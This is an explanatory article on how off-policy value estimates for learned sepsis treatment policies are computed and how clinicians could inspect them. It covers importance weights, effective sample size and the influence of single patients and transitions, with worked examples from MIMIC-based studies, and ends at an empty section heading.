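# Making off-policy value estimates for treatment policies inspectable by clinicians

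## Estimating a treatment policy's value from past patients

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well one way of making decisions would perform, using data collected while people made those decisions in another way. In medicine, it is often used to evaluate a treatment policy, a rule that chooses a treatment based on a patient's current condition. Researchers can use computers to learn such rules from hospital records. Trying an unproven rule on patients could harm them, so researchers first use records of patients whom clinicians treated without the rule to estimate what would have happened under it. The estimate is usually a single number.

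### Sepsis as a decision problem

Most of this work concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Clinicians give intravenous fluids to restore blood flow. If fluids alone don't keep blood pressure high enough, the patient is in septic shock, and clinicians add a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020). Nobody has settled how to balance the two treatments. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026), reporting the ARISE FLUIDS trial, still described the best early approach as unknown, with arguments both for giving more fluid and for starting the vasopressor early.

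The best-known attempt to learn a treatment policy from patient records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. They built it on MIMIC-III, an open, anonymised database of 61,532 intensive-care admissions to a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. (Much of the later work uses MIMIC-III or its successor, MIMIC-IV.) For 17,083 admissions with sepsis, they extracted 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and treatments already given, and divided each stay into four-hour steps covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis.

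In the AI Clinician, the *state* is a summary of the patient at the start of a step. Every summary is assigned to one of 750 clusters of similar measurements, and two further states stand for death and discharge. The *action* is the pair of doses for the next four hours. Each drug has five levels (none, plus four quartiles of the doses that clinicians gave), which makes 25 actions. The top fluid level starts at about 530 mL over four hours. The *reward* is the score for a step. It is zero until the last step, when it is +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies. A *transition* is one recorded step, with its state, action, reward and next state. A *trajectory* is a patient's whole sequence of transitions.

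A *policy* assigns each action a probability in each state. Its *value* is the average total reward that patients would obtain under it, $V^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where the discount factor γ (0.99 in the AI Clinician) reduces a reward's weight slightly for each step into the future. The *behaviour policy* is how the clinicians treated patients, which researchers have to estimate from the records. The *evaluation policy* is the learned rule.

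Two papers from 2026 still use parts of this design. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues have a language model propose the doses but keep MIMIC-III, the four-hour steps and the 25 actions. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* tests its estimator on ICU-Sepsis, a simulated benchmark with 716 states and 25 actions that other researchers derived from MIMIC-III.

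### Filling in the outcomes that nobody recorded

The direct way to measure a policy's value is to treat many patients with it and count the survivors. Komorowski and colleagues ruled this out for a new policy because a bad one would endanger patients, and *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (2025) gives safety and ethics as the reason researchers in this field so often train and evaluate on historical data alone. But patient records contain outcomes only for the treatments that clinicians gave. If a patient received a litre of fluid and lived, the chart doesn't show how the same patient would have done on a vasopressor, and every estimator has to make up for that missing information somehow.

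**Importance sampling** fills it with other real patients.

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n,\qquad w_n=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The estimate averages the total reward $R_n$ of each recorded patient $n$, weighted by how many times as likely their treatment was under the evaluation policy $\pi_e$ as under the behaviour policy $\pi_b$. This ratio is the importance weight $w_n$. If clinicians gave the recorded dose to one in five similar patients and the evaluation policy always gives it, that step multiplies the patient's weight by 5, and two such steps multiply it by 25. A single step at which the evaluation policy would never have given the recorded dose sets the weight to zero.

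Jiang and Li (2015) note in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that this estimator is unbiased but that its variance easily grows exponentially with the number of steps. A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$, which adds some bias but reduces variance. Komorowski and colleagues used this variant. Because their learned policy always picked a single action in each state, most weights would have been zero, so they softened the policy for the evaluation by giving the preferred action a probability of 99% and the other actions the remaining 1%.

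On a second database of 79,073 admissions to 128 American hospitals, the median estimates were 56.9 for the clinicians and 84.5 for the AI policy. A patient who survives a full 72-hour record of 18 steps contributes 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or about 84, and one who dies subtracts the same amount. Hospital mortality in this database was 16.4%, so the clinicians' value should be near 57, as it is. For records of the same length, an estimate of 84.5 implies almost no deaths, though shorter records would allow a few. The estimate alone cannot show whether the policy would prevent nearly all sepsis deaths in these hospitals or the weights were concentrated on patients who happened to survive.

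**Fitted Q-evaluation** fills the gap with a learned prediction. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) introduced it in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*. It repeats one regression many times:

$$\hat Q_k=\arg\min_{f}\sum_{i}\Big(f(s_i,a_i)-\big[r_i+\gamma\,\hat Q_{k-1}(s'_i,\pi_e(s'_i))\big]\Big)^2$$

The method fits a function that predicts future reward from state and treatment, assuming the evaluation policy takes over from the next step. In the sepsis problem, if the function starts at zero everywhere, the first pass gains information only from each patient's last step, where the patient lives or dies. Each later pass carries that information back another four hours, so a 72-hour record needs 18 passes. The value estimate is the average prediction over patients' initial states when the evaluation policy chooses the first treatment.

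This method uses every transition, including those of patients whom importance sampling would discard, and has lower variance. However, it can be biased because the term $\hat Q_{k-1}(s'_i,\pi_e(s'_i))$ is a prediction for the treatment that the evaluation policy would give next, and the regression produces this prediction even if no clinician ever gave that treatment to a similar patient. Jiang and Li point out that this bias is generally hard to quantify from data.

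**Simulation** makes up for missing data by generating artificial patients. Researchers fit a model $\hat P$ of how a patient's state changes after each treatment. They then produce simulated runs, called roll-outs, by starting the model from a real patient's initial state and letting the evaluation policy choose the doses.

$$\hat V_{\text{sim}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\hat r^{(m)}_t,\qquad a_t\sim\pi_e(\cdot\mid s_t),\quad s_{t+1}\sim\hat P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$$

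This estimate is the average outcome of $M$ simulated patients treated under the new policy, so it can only be as good as the model that simulates them. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) fitted such a model to sepsis patients from MIMIC-III in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. With their discount factor of 0.95 and stays averaging 13 steps, a policy under which nobody died would have a value of about 50. The model put the learned policy at about 70, which they interpreted as no deaths and stays shortened to under six steps. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which presents a sepsis system that plans treatment with a learned patient model, reports both a weighted importance sampling estimate and a simulated one. It also reports that the first has high variance when the policy departs from practice and that the second depends on the model's fidelity.

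Doubly robust estimators start from a fitted value function and add an importance-weighted correction for the difference between its predictions and what happened to the recorded patients. If either the weights or the value function is right, the estimate approaches the true value as the amount of data grows, though large weights can still make it unstable.

### What the estimators assume

All of these methods need *overlap*, which means that clinicians must sometimes have made the same choices for similar patients as the evaluation policy would. Without it, importance sampling has no matching patients to use, and the other methods extrapolate. Komorowski and colleagues tried to secure overlap by excluding transitions that occurred fewer than five times in the training data. Clinicians hardly ever leave the sickest patients untreated, and estimates for these patients can favour giving no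 treatment.

They also need the record to contain every important cause of both treatment and outcome. A missing cause is called an *unmeasured confounder*. Sicker patients receive more aggressive treatment and die more often, so an analysis that doesn't account for severity will make treatment look harmful. Clinicians' intentions can also be confounders. When a team decides that further treatment is futile, it stops the vasopressor and the patient dies, and the database shows a stopped drug followed by a death. To keep such cases from biasing the AI Clinician, its developers excluded patients whose vasopressors had been stopped by the end of the data and who died within 24 hours. This exclusion is reasonable, but because it depends on the death itself, it would also remove a patient who died after a team mistakenly stopped the vasopressor too early.

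Gottesman and colleagues (2018) stress that no statistic can verify that the record includes all the confounders. An E-value measures how strong a missing confounder would have to be to account for an estimated benefit. *ABC’S of AI* (2026), a guide for clinicians, discusses OVISS, a 2025 study of a learned rule for when to start vasopressin, an additional vasopressor, in septic shock. The study projected an odds ratio for death of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91) had clinicians followed the rule. Because death is common in septic shock, that odds ratio corresponds to an E-value of 1.46, which the guide uses to explain the term. A confounder could account for the whole apparent benefit if it made vasopressin about one and a half times as likely and death less likely by the same factor. Judging whether such a confounder exists requires knowing how clinicians decide to start vasopressin.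 *Septischer Schock* (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, November 2026) reported a randomised trial in which starting vasopressin earlier did not lower mortality. The trial compared earlier with later treatment and did not test the learned rule, so it doesn't refute the projection.

The last shared assumption is that the *state* holds enough of the patient's history. Fitted Q-evaluation and simulation need this to predict what comes next, and importance sampling needs it to estimate the clinicians' treatment probabilities correctly. For a patient on a vasopressor, for example, the cumulative dose may matter as well as the latest one. Gottesman and colleagues (2018) showed that a learned policy can depend heavily on how the state is defined. They clustered patients' current measurements into 100 states and learned a sepsis policy, then repeated the procedure four times, changing only the random starting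 point of the clustering. The new policies agreed with the original on just 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%.

### What a confidence interval leaves out

Published estimates usually come with a confidence interval, but a narrow interval does not show that the estimate is sound. The interval describes how much the estimate would vary if the researchers drew another sample of patients from the same source and repeated the analysis. For the AI Clinician paper, Komorowski and colleagues resampled their patients at random 2,000 times. If sicker patients got more vasopressor for reasons that the database omits, that was true in all 2,000 samples, and every estimate contains the resulting error. Resampling also cannot add data on treatments that clinicians never gave. Komorowski and colleagues also caution that their interval may be biased because weighted importance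 sampling is biased.

*Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (Bansal and Sharma, 2025) evaluates learned policies on MIMIC-IV using several methods. With all the weight on survival and none on length of stay, one policy scored 0.883 by weighted importance sampling and 0.502 by fitted Q-evaluation, with confidence intervals 0.005 and 0.002 wide. If both methods estimate the same quantity, at least one of these intervals misses it by far more than the interval's width.

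Modelling choices can also change an estimate. The AI Clinician's developers held the learned policy fixed and estimated the behaviour policy from 500 different clusterings of the training data. The AI policy's 95% lower bound was above the clinicians' upper bound in 66.4% of the clusterings, but not in the rest.

### Readable, sensible, credible

Reviewers can mistake a policy's readability for evidence that it helps patients. Pei and colleagues give their language model named clinical fields such as heart rate and lactate, and a separate model writes a rationale after the dose is fixed. This lets a clinician see what information accompanied a recommendation, but not whether patients would live longer. They warn that readers can mistake a fluent justification for evidence of benefit. They estimate benefit from the recorded outcomes, the weights and a fitted value function, without using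 the rationale. Their doubly robust estimate is a gain of 0.214 over clinicians (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300).

Clinicians can judge without a value estimate whether a recommendation is sensible for a particular patient. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) used 24 patient scenarios to study how the AI Clinician's suggestions affect the doses that doctors prescribe. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS*, a study protocol, proposes a "Clinician Turing Test" of whether clinicians can distinguish a system's recommendations from treatments their colleagues gave. This test is useful for catching dangerous advice, but a policy that copied current practice perfectly would pass it without saving any more patients than current practice does.

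Whether an estimated value is credible depends on the data and assumptions behind it, which a clinician can't see by reading the policy or its recommendations. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) argues for including clinicians in the evaluation by showing them the recorded steps whose removal would change the estimate most. For importance sampling, clinicians could review the few patients with large weights, and for simulation, they could compare the model's predicted patient courses with real ones. They can then judge whether to believe the data by asking whether a sudden recovery was real or a charting error, whether a patient resembles the others whose predicted outcomes depend on that patient's data, and whether the bedside team had an unrecorded reason for choosing a dose.

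## Which patients carry an importance-sampling estimate

An importance-sampling estimate is a weighted average over real patients, so a reviewer can identify the patients it depends on and read their charts. In sepsis studies, one or two patients out of several hundred may account for most of the weight.

### How a weight builds up over a stay

A patient's importance weight is the product of one probability ratio for each step of the stay. Many learned policies are deterministic, so they always choose the same dose in the same state. For these policies, the ratio is one divided by the clinicians' probability of giving that dose if the clinician gave it, and zero otherwise. If a clinician gives the policy's preferred dose for twelve steps and a different one at the thirteenth, the weight is zero and the patient drops out of the estimate. This happens however small the difference in dose, and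 whether the clinician or the policy was right.

Longer stays give clinicians more chances to depart from the policy. If clinicians match the policy at 70% of steps, independently each time, 24% of four-step stays match throughout, but only 1% of thirteen-step stays do. Among the stays that match, those with unusual treatment get the largest weights. For example, if clinicians give the matching dose half the time at each of thirteen steps, a patient who received all thirteen matching doses has a weight of 2¹³, or 8,192. The patients with the largest weights therefore tend to be those whom clinicians treated in an uncommon way for many steps, and a reviewer has good reason to ask why.

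Researchers can avoid zero weights by softening a deterministic policy, but the size of the remaining weights depends on how they soften it. If the 24 actions the AI Clinician does not recommend share a 1% probability evenly, and clinicians gave the recorded dose to one in five similar patients, a mismatch multiplies the patient's weight by about 0.002 and a match multiplies it by 4.95. A single mismatch therefore leaves the patient with less than 0.1% of the weight that a match would have given. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) instead mixes in 10% of the estimated behaviour policy, so every mismatch multiplies the weight by 0.1, however rare the dose. More patients keep a usable weight, but the estimate then describes a policy that follows ordinary practice a tenth of the time.

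Weights also become very unequal when the evaluation policy gives every treatment some probability. Suppose clinicians choose evenly between two doses and the evaluation policy picks one of them 90% of the time. Each step multiplies a patient's weight by 1.8 or 0.2. The average factor is 1, but a patient who gets each dose once has a weight of 0.36. After 13 steps the typical weight (the geometric mean) is about 0.001, and the large weights of the few patients with long runs of the preferred dose keep the expected average at 1.

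Shen, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *State Relevance for Off-Policy Evaluation*, proved general versions of both effects. Each additional factor lowers the expected logarithm of the weight and, if the factors are independent, raises the variance. In a finite sample, short stays therefore tend to get too much weight, even if their care did not follow the policy especially well. They propose leaving out the factors for states in which the choice of action does not affect the expected outcome. This keeps the estimate unbiased if the analyst identifies those states correctly. Their algorithm tests each state statistically and treats the choice as irrelevant unless the data show otherwise, so with few patients it could omit decisions that mattered.

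### What one patient contributes

The influence of a patient is the change in the estimate when that patient leaves the data. Write $w_j$ for the patient's weight, $g_j$ for their total reward and $\hat v$ for the estimate from all $N$ patients. In ordinary importance sampling the weighted rewards add up to $N\hat v$. Taking out patient $j$ removes $w_jg_j$ from that total and leaves $N-1$ patients to average over:

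$$I_j=\frac{N\hat v-w_jg_j}{N-1}-\hat v=\frac{\hat v-w_jg_j}{N-1}$$

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, $W$, so removing the patient also reduces the denominator by $w_j$:

$$I_j=\frac{W\hat v-w_jg_j}{W-w_j}-\hat v=\frac{w_j(\hat v-g_j)}{W-w_j}$$

Gottesman and colleagues (2020) derived both formulas. Once the totals are stored, each patient takes one short calculation. The formulas hold the behaviour policy fixed, but re-estimating it without the patient would also change every other patient's weight.

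A made-up example with five patients shows how much the two versions can differ. An outcome of 1 means that the patient survived.

| Patient | Weight | Outcome | Weighted estimate without this patient | Influence, weighted | Influence, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | +0.02 | +2.35 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0.94 | −0.003 | +1.85 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0.98 | +0.04 | +2.35 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 0.93 | −0.007 | +1.10 |
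| E | 40 | 1 | 0.70 | −0.24 | −7.65 |

The weights sum to 50 and the survivors hold 47 of them, so the weighted estimate of the survival rate is 0.94. Without patient E, the estimate would be 7/10, or 0.70. If E had died, it would have been 0.14. The estimate therefore depends mostly on E's outcome, and a clinician who learned that E recovered for reasons unrelated to the doses would have little reason to believe the estimate.

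The ordinary estimate is 47/5, or 9.4, which is impossible for a survival rate. With a correct behaviour policy and adequate overlap, weights average about 1 over many patients, but here they average 10. An average far from 1 suggests that the sample is too small or the behaviour policy is wrong. This problem doesn't show in the weighted estimate, which always stays within the range of the recorded outcomes. Gottesman and colleagues (2018) make the same point about sepsis data, where their ordinary estimates missed the possible range by many orders of magnitude, which they took as a reason to be careful with the weighted estimates too.

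Effective sample size condenses the concentration of the weights into one number:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

If all outcomes are equally variable, a weighted average is about as precise as a plain average over a number of patients equal to the effective sample size. This is $N$ when all weights are equal and close to 1 when a single weight dominates. For the five patients above, it is 2,500/1,634, or about 1.5. In the two-dose example, it falls by a factor of about 1.64 with each step, so after 13 steps roughly 620 patients have an effective sample size of 1.

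A reviewer needs both effective sample size and influence because only influence depends on outcomes. If all five patients had survived, the weighted estimate would be 1 and removing any one of them would not change it, so every influence would be zero. The effective sample size would still be 1.5. This matters in intensive care because most patients survive, so the few with large weights can easily all be survivors.

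Per-decision importance sampling multiplies each reward only by the factors up to the step at which it arrives. Its influence formula has the same form as the ordinary one, with the sum of the patient's separately weighted rewards in place of $w_jg_j$. When the only reward is survival or death at the end, as in the AI Clinician, that sum equals $w_jg_j$, so the unweighted estimate does not change.

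For a doubly robust estimate, the patient's contribution includes the fitted value function's predictions. If the clinician disagrees with the policy at the first step, the patient still contributes the predicted value of their initial state in place of their real outcome. The formula also treats the value function as fixed, so it misses any effect the patient had on fitting it. The weighted doubly robust version normalises the weights separately at each step, so a patient's influence is a sum over steps.

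The list of patients to review depends on the estimator. In a simulation of cancer treatment, Gottesman and colleagues (2020) used the same data to compute each trajectory's influence on the value estimate under ordinary, weighted and per-decision importance sampling. The five most influential trajectories were different for each estimator.

### Reward coding and excluded patients

In ordinary importance sampling, which patients matter depends on whether survival and death are coded as 1 and 0 or as +1 and −1, although it should not. Under 0/1 coding, the product $w_jg_j$ is zero for every patient who died, so patients A and C have the same influence in the table despite their different weights.

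Suppose patient E, with the weight of 40, had died. Under 0/1 coding, the ordinary estimate would be 1.4, and E's influence would be 0.35, smaller in size than the 0.90 of patient D, who survived with a weight of 5. Under −1/+1 coding, E's influence would be 8.2 and D's would be 3.05 in size. A clinician reviewing the most influential patient would therefore open D's chart under 0/1 coding and E's under −1/+1 coding. The ranking changes because adding a constant to every reward adds that constant times the average weight to the ordinary estimate, and removing a heavy patient changes the average weight.

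In the weighted version the constant cancels, and the recoding doubles every influence. Percentages are less safe because they can depend on the coding. Gottesman and colleagues (2020) divide the size of the influence by the size of the estimate and, in their experiments, flag anything above 5%. In the original example, patient C's weighted influence is 4.2% of the estimate under 0/1 coding and 8.9% under −1/+1 coding, so the reviewer would see C only under the second coding. It seems safer to report the influence in deaths per hundred patients, which doesn't depend on the coding.

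Excluded patients create a harder problem because a patient with zero weight doesn't affect the weighted estimate. If the example included 95 more patients, all of whom died and none of whom received the policy's doses throughout, the weighted estimate would still be 0.94 and the effective sample size would still be 1.5. The ranking of influential patients would also stay the same, so a reviewer working down it would never see any of the 95. The ordinary estimate would fall to 0.47, which looks reasonable only because the extra patients enlarge the denominator.

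Leaving out patients with zero weight may be legitimate, since their records don't show what the policy's doses would have done. But if they were sicker than the patients who remain, the estimate describes a healthier group than the one treated. To catch this, the reviewer needs to compare patients with and without weight on severity, length of stay and mortality. It would also help to see the step at which each excluded patient's weight reached zero, because that is where the clinician gave a dose the policy would not have given.

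### What the sepsis weights looked like in 2018

Gottesman and colleagues (2018) made part of this comparison for a deterministic sepsis policy learned from MIMIC-III. They split 19,275 patients into training and test sets 50 times and counted the test patients with non-zero weight. They called this count the effective sample size, although it is a looser measure than the formula above because it ignores differences among the non-zero weights. On average, 25 of the 3,855 test patients had non-zero weight. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 in the full dataset.

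Disagreement with clinicians was only part of the cause. The researchers also evaluated a policy that always gives the dose clinicians most often chose in each state, which is as close to practice as a deterministic policy can get. It kept 167 patients, whose stays averaged 6 intervals, and lost the other 96% because hardly anyone receives the most common treatment at every step of a long stay.

They then evaluated a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors. By weighted per-decision importance sampling, it appeared to beat the learned policy, the clinicians and random dosing. The only patients who matched it throughout were those whom clinicians had left untreated, and these were less sick to begin with. (The weighted doubly robust estimator favoured the learned policy instead, but it relied on a model that was too optimistic.)

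Recording severity perfectly in the state would not necessarily have fixed this. In a very large sample, a rare untreated patient in severe shock would get an enormous weight and represent all the treated ones, but a test set of a few thousand may contain no such patient. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, describe the same failure for a policy that withholds treatment only from critical patients. Clinicians almost never withhold treatment from these patients, so the weights of critical patients tend towards zero and most of the deaths disappear from the estimate. The exception they mention is a family's decision to stop extraordinary measures. A patient left untreated for that reason could receive a very large weight, and the data might not record why treatment was withheld.

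*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), the developers' reply to a related criticism of the AI Clinician, argues that importance sampling uses the segments of a stay where the two policies agree, that little can be concluded from the segments where they differ, and that nothing indicated a preference for the least sick patients. The argument is right that disagreement lowers a patient's weight whichever policy was correct. But a whole-stay weight depends on agreement over the whole stay, which favours short stays. In Sun and Tang's MIMIC-III cohort, survivors averaged 45.7 hours in intensive care and patients who died averaged 61.4, so extra weight on short stays would probably raise estimated survival. The 2018 counts come from a different learned policy that was not softened, so they don't settle what happened in the AI Clinician's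 evaluation. The AI Clinician's own weights, broken down by severity and length of stay, could show what happened.

### Longer steps and policies closer to practice

Since every step adds a factor, one way to raise effective sample size is to use fewer steps. Sun and Tang tested this on 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III by repeating the same analysis with steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. They estimated the behaviour policy from each patient's nearest neighbours and kept 15% of the stays for testing, or about 2,750. For policies that they trained with this behaviour policy and tested at the same step size, the effective sample size was 48 at one hour, 81 at two, 162 at four and 306 at eight. (Policies that they trained with a neural network instead showed no steady rise.)

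Some of that increase comes from the analysis itself. The researchers required each chosen policy to have a minimum effective sample size, which they set by hand and raised from 40 for one-hour steps to 275 for eight-hour steps. They also capped each weight at 1.438 to the power of the number of steps. For a 48-hour stay, the cap is about 37 million with one-hour steps and about 9 with eight-hour steps, so it limits the weights far more when steps are long. The largest effective sample size among all candidate policies, which doesn't depend on the hand-set minimum, also rose, from about 80 with one-hour steps to more than 350 with eight-hour steps.

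Longer steps also change what is being estimated, because they ignore when treatment was given within a step. An eight-hour action records only the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose, so two patients can count as having received the same treatment even if one got the vasopressor six hours before the other. A clinician who thinks timing is the important part of the decision gains little from the larger effective sample size.

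The choice of behaviour model also affects how evenly the weights are spread across patients. Sun and Tang report evaluations only with the neighbour-based model because a neural network gave low effective sample sizes. Averaging over hundreds of neighbours makes the estimated probabilities less extreme, which evens out the weights even if actual practice was more predictable than the average suggests. A higher effective sample size can therefore result from a less detailed estimate of what clinicians do.

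Their results also show that a small effective sample size can make a policy look better than it is. On the validation data, estimated survival was close to 100% for policies with a small effective sample size and declined as it grew, compared with 94.09% for the clinicians. At the clinicians' survival rate, five randomly chosen patients would all survive nearly three times in four, so a policy whose estimate rests on about five patients will often score 100% without being any better than the clinicians. Picking the highest score among many candidates makes this problem worse. For all four final neighbour-based policies with matching step sizes, the confidence interval included the clinicians' figure. Of the four neural-network policies, only the one-hour policy had an interval entirely above that figure, by a tenth of a percentage point.

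Restricting the policy is a more direct way to keep the weights even. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) used a decision tree to estimate which treatments clinicians favour in each state, then built policies that choose only among the one, two or three most common. They tested these policies on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, using records of up to 24 hours and the AI Clinician's rewards of +100 and −100. They repeated the analysis over 50 splits of the data.

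| Policy | Value (weighted importance sampling) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Three commonest treatments | 75.1 | 628.9 |
| Two commonest treatments | 74.6 | 277.7 |
| Commonest treatment only | 74.1 | 64.1 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 83.0 | 19.3 |
| Q-learning on clustered states | 86.0 | 14.0 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 67.3 | 6.5 |
| Deep Q-learning | 89.3 | 1.7 |
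| Random treatment | 97.9 | 1.6 |

The four Q-learning rows are policies from standard reinforcement-learning methods. Random dosing has the highest estimated value, which corresponds to about 1% of patients dying, compared with 14% under the clinicians. But its effective sample size is 1.6, equivalent to fewer than two patients, and a patient picked at random from this cohort would probably survive. Across the splits, the middle half of its estimates ranged from 59.7 to 99.6, compared with 73.7 to 76.6 for the three-treatment policy.

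Chance is a much less likely explanation for that policy's gain of 3.5 points, or slightly under two deaths per hundred patients, but confounding could still explain it. The policy differs from practice by dropping uncommon treatments. If clinicians gave those treatments to patients who looked worse than their charts suggest, dropping the treatments would seem to save lives. Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured confounders may remain, and a larger effective sample size does not remove them. They also tried choosing whichever of the three most common treatments had the best recorded outcomes. The estimated value rose to 85.3, and the effective sample size fell to 6.9.

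Even a large cohort can yield a small effective sample size. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluates a learned policy for antithrombotic drugs, which prevent blood clots, after stroke. The effective sample size was 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21%, compared with a rule-of-thumb minimum of 10%. Ninety-four patients would be respectable in some of the sepsis studies, so the count is worth reporting along with the percentage, because the count relates to precision and the percentage to how far the policy departs from practice.

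The largest weight in the stroke study was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. If the weights were correct, they would average at most 1, and the chance of one this large among 44,894 patients would be less than one in ten billion. The estimated behaviour policy must have been badly wrong about that patient, giving almost no probability to treatments that clinicians chose. Such a patient would be an obvious choice to show a clinician, who may see at once why the treatment was ordinary.

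### A language-model policy resting on two patients

Pei and colleagues report these diagnostics in unusual detail for their language-model sepsis policy. They estimate a gain of 0.214 over clinicians, on a scale from −1 (death) to +1 (survival), from 500 test patients with an effective sample size of 1.9. The patient with the largest final importance weight had 333.4 times the average, or two-thirds of the total. These figures imply that the patient with the second-largest weight had at least another fifth, so two of the 500 patients accounted for more than 85% of the total weight.

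The estimator is doubly robust, so the gain does not depend on those two patients alone. Fitted Q-evaluation alone gives 0.685 for the policy and 0.567 for clinicians, a gain of 0.118. The importance-weighted corrections add the other 0.096, about 45% of the reported gain. Pei and colleagues treat agreement between the two estimates as more informative than either alone, but note that both use the same fitted predictions. This shared input makes the agreement weaker support than two independent methods would provide.

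The size of the estimate is another reason for caution. Records average between nine and ten steps, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a policy under which nobody died would score roughly 0.92. The learned policy scored 0.881, which would mean nearly everyone survived in a group where 15.2% died. A version without one of the policy's filters scored 1.022, above the highest possible value.

Pei and colleagues limited each step's factor to between 1/20 and 20, which changed 47% of the factors. Most of those must have been below 1/20, because factors average at most 1 over clinicians' own choices, and so no more than about one step in twenty should exceed 20 if the behaviour policy is right. So at roughly two steps in five, the policy would have given the clinician's dose less than a twentieth as often as clinicians did. Removing the limit barely changed the estimate, from 0.881 to 0.877, so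 the clipping itself does not explain the gain. The share of factors clipped does show how often the policy departs from practice, even though it picks from doses proposed by a model trained on clinicians' choices.

A low clipping rate would not have been reassuring by itself. Random dosing had only 0.84% of its factors clipped, yet its effective sample size was 1.0. A separate numerical model trained to imitate clinicians had 0.19% clipped and an effective sample size of 2.46. Pei and colleagues attribute this to small differences that compound over a stay. They had also sharpened the imitation model's probabilities, so it chose common doses more often than clinicians do. They note a similar result from Lee and colleagues, whose 2024 policy for dosing the sedative dexmedetomidine had an effective sample size of 3.33 from 2,531 admissions.

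At a second hospital, with 571 patients, Pei and colleagues enforced overlap before evaluation by blending each learned policy with the local clinicians' estimated policy. They chose the blend using validation patients. At every time point, the effective sample size had to be at least 10% of the number of validation patients (and no fewer than ten), and no patient could have more than 10% of the weight. The estimated gain was 0.058, with a confidence interval from −0.043 to 0.172.

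The blend includes ordinary practice and the test covered only vasopressor doses, so this smaller gain is not evidence that the original policy fails. The blending that made the weights acceptable also made random dosing indistinguishable from current care by this estimator, with both scoring 0.330.

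## Computing the influence of single transitions in fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation does not assign weights to patients, and its prediction for one patient can combine transitions from many other patients' stays. Gottesman and colleagues (2020) therefore measure the influence of each transition by calculating what the estimate would be without it.

### Total, individual and normalised influence

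As with a patient's influence in importance sampling, the *total influence* of transition $j$ is the change in the value estimate when it leaves the data:

$$I_j=\hat v_{-j}-\hat v$$

Here $\hat v_{-j}$ is the estimate without transition $j$. A negative influence means that the transition was raising the estimate. The *individual influence* is the change in a single prediction, the one for the state and treatment at the start of transition $i$:

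$$I_{i,j}=\hat q_{-j}(s_i,a_i)-\hat q(s_i,a_i)$$

Total influence is the average of the individual influences over patients' first steps. It includes only those where the clinician gave the treatment that the evaluation policy would choose, so if the two agree mostly on milder cases, the average mostly describes milder cases. Gottesman and colleagues apply their 5% cut-off to *normalised influence*, $|I_j|/|\hat v|$.

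In a made-up example without discounting, four patients start in similar states, receive the policy's treatment and earn no reward at that step. Three move to a state with 20 comparable next steps in the data, meaning steps that start from a similar state and use the treatment the policy would choose there. Fifteen of these earn a reward of 1 and five earn 0. The fourth moves to a state with only one comparable next step, which earns 1. The estimated value is ¾ × 15/20 + ¼ × 1, or 0.8125.

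| Transition removed | New value | Influence | Normalised influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lone next step | 0.5625 | −0.250 | 31% |
| One of the 15 next steps with reward 1 | 0.803 | −0.010 | 1.2% |
| One of the 5 next steps with reward 0 | 0.842 | +0.030 | 3.6% |
| The first step that leads to the lone step | 0.750 | −0.063 | 7.7% |
| One of the other three first steps | 0.833 | +0.021 | 2.6% |

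Without the lone next step, the data contain nothing about what would happen to the fourth patient under the policy. The method counts the missing prediction as zero, so the estimate falls by a quarter of a point. Removing any one of the 20 comparable steps changes the estimate by less than 4%, because 19 similar ones remain.

### Why refitting takes too long

Removing a transition changes the average outcome for comparable steps. This changes the regression targets of the steps that lead into them, then the targets of the steps before those, and so on back to admission. In the example, removing the lone step lowers the prediction for all four patients, including the three whose trajectories don't include it, because the method averages over their similar first steps.

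Gottesman and colleagues derived formulas that compute each transition's influence by reusing quantities from a single fit. The obvious alternative is to delete each of the $N$ transitions in turn and refit everything. The intensive-care data they used for evaluation had 6,863 transitions, so at one minute per fit this would take almost five days, and the analyst would have to start again after changing the policy, the reward or the definition of similarity.

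### The nearest-neighbour method

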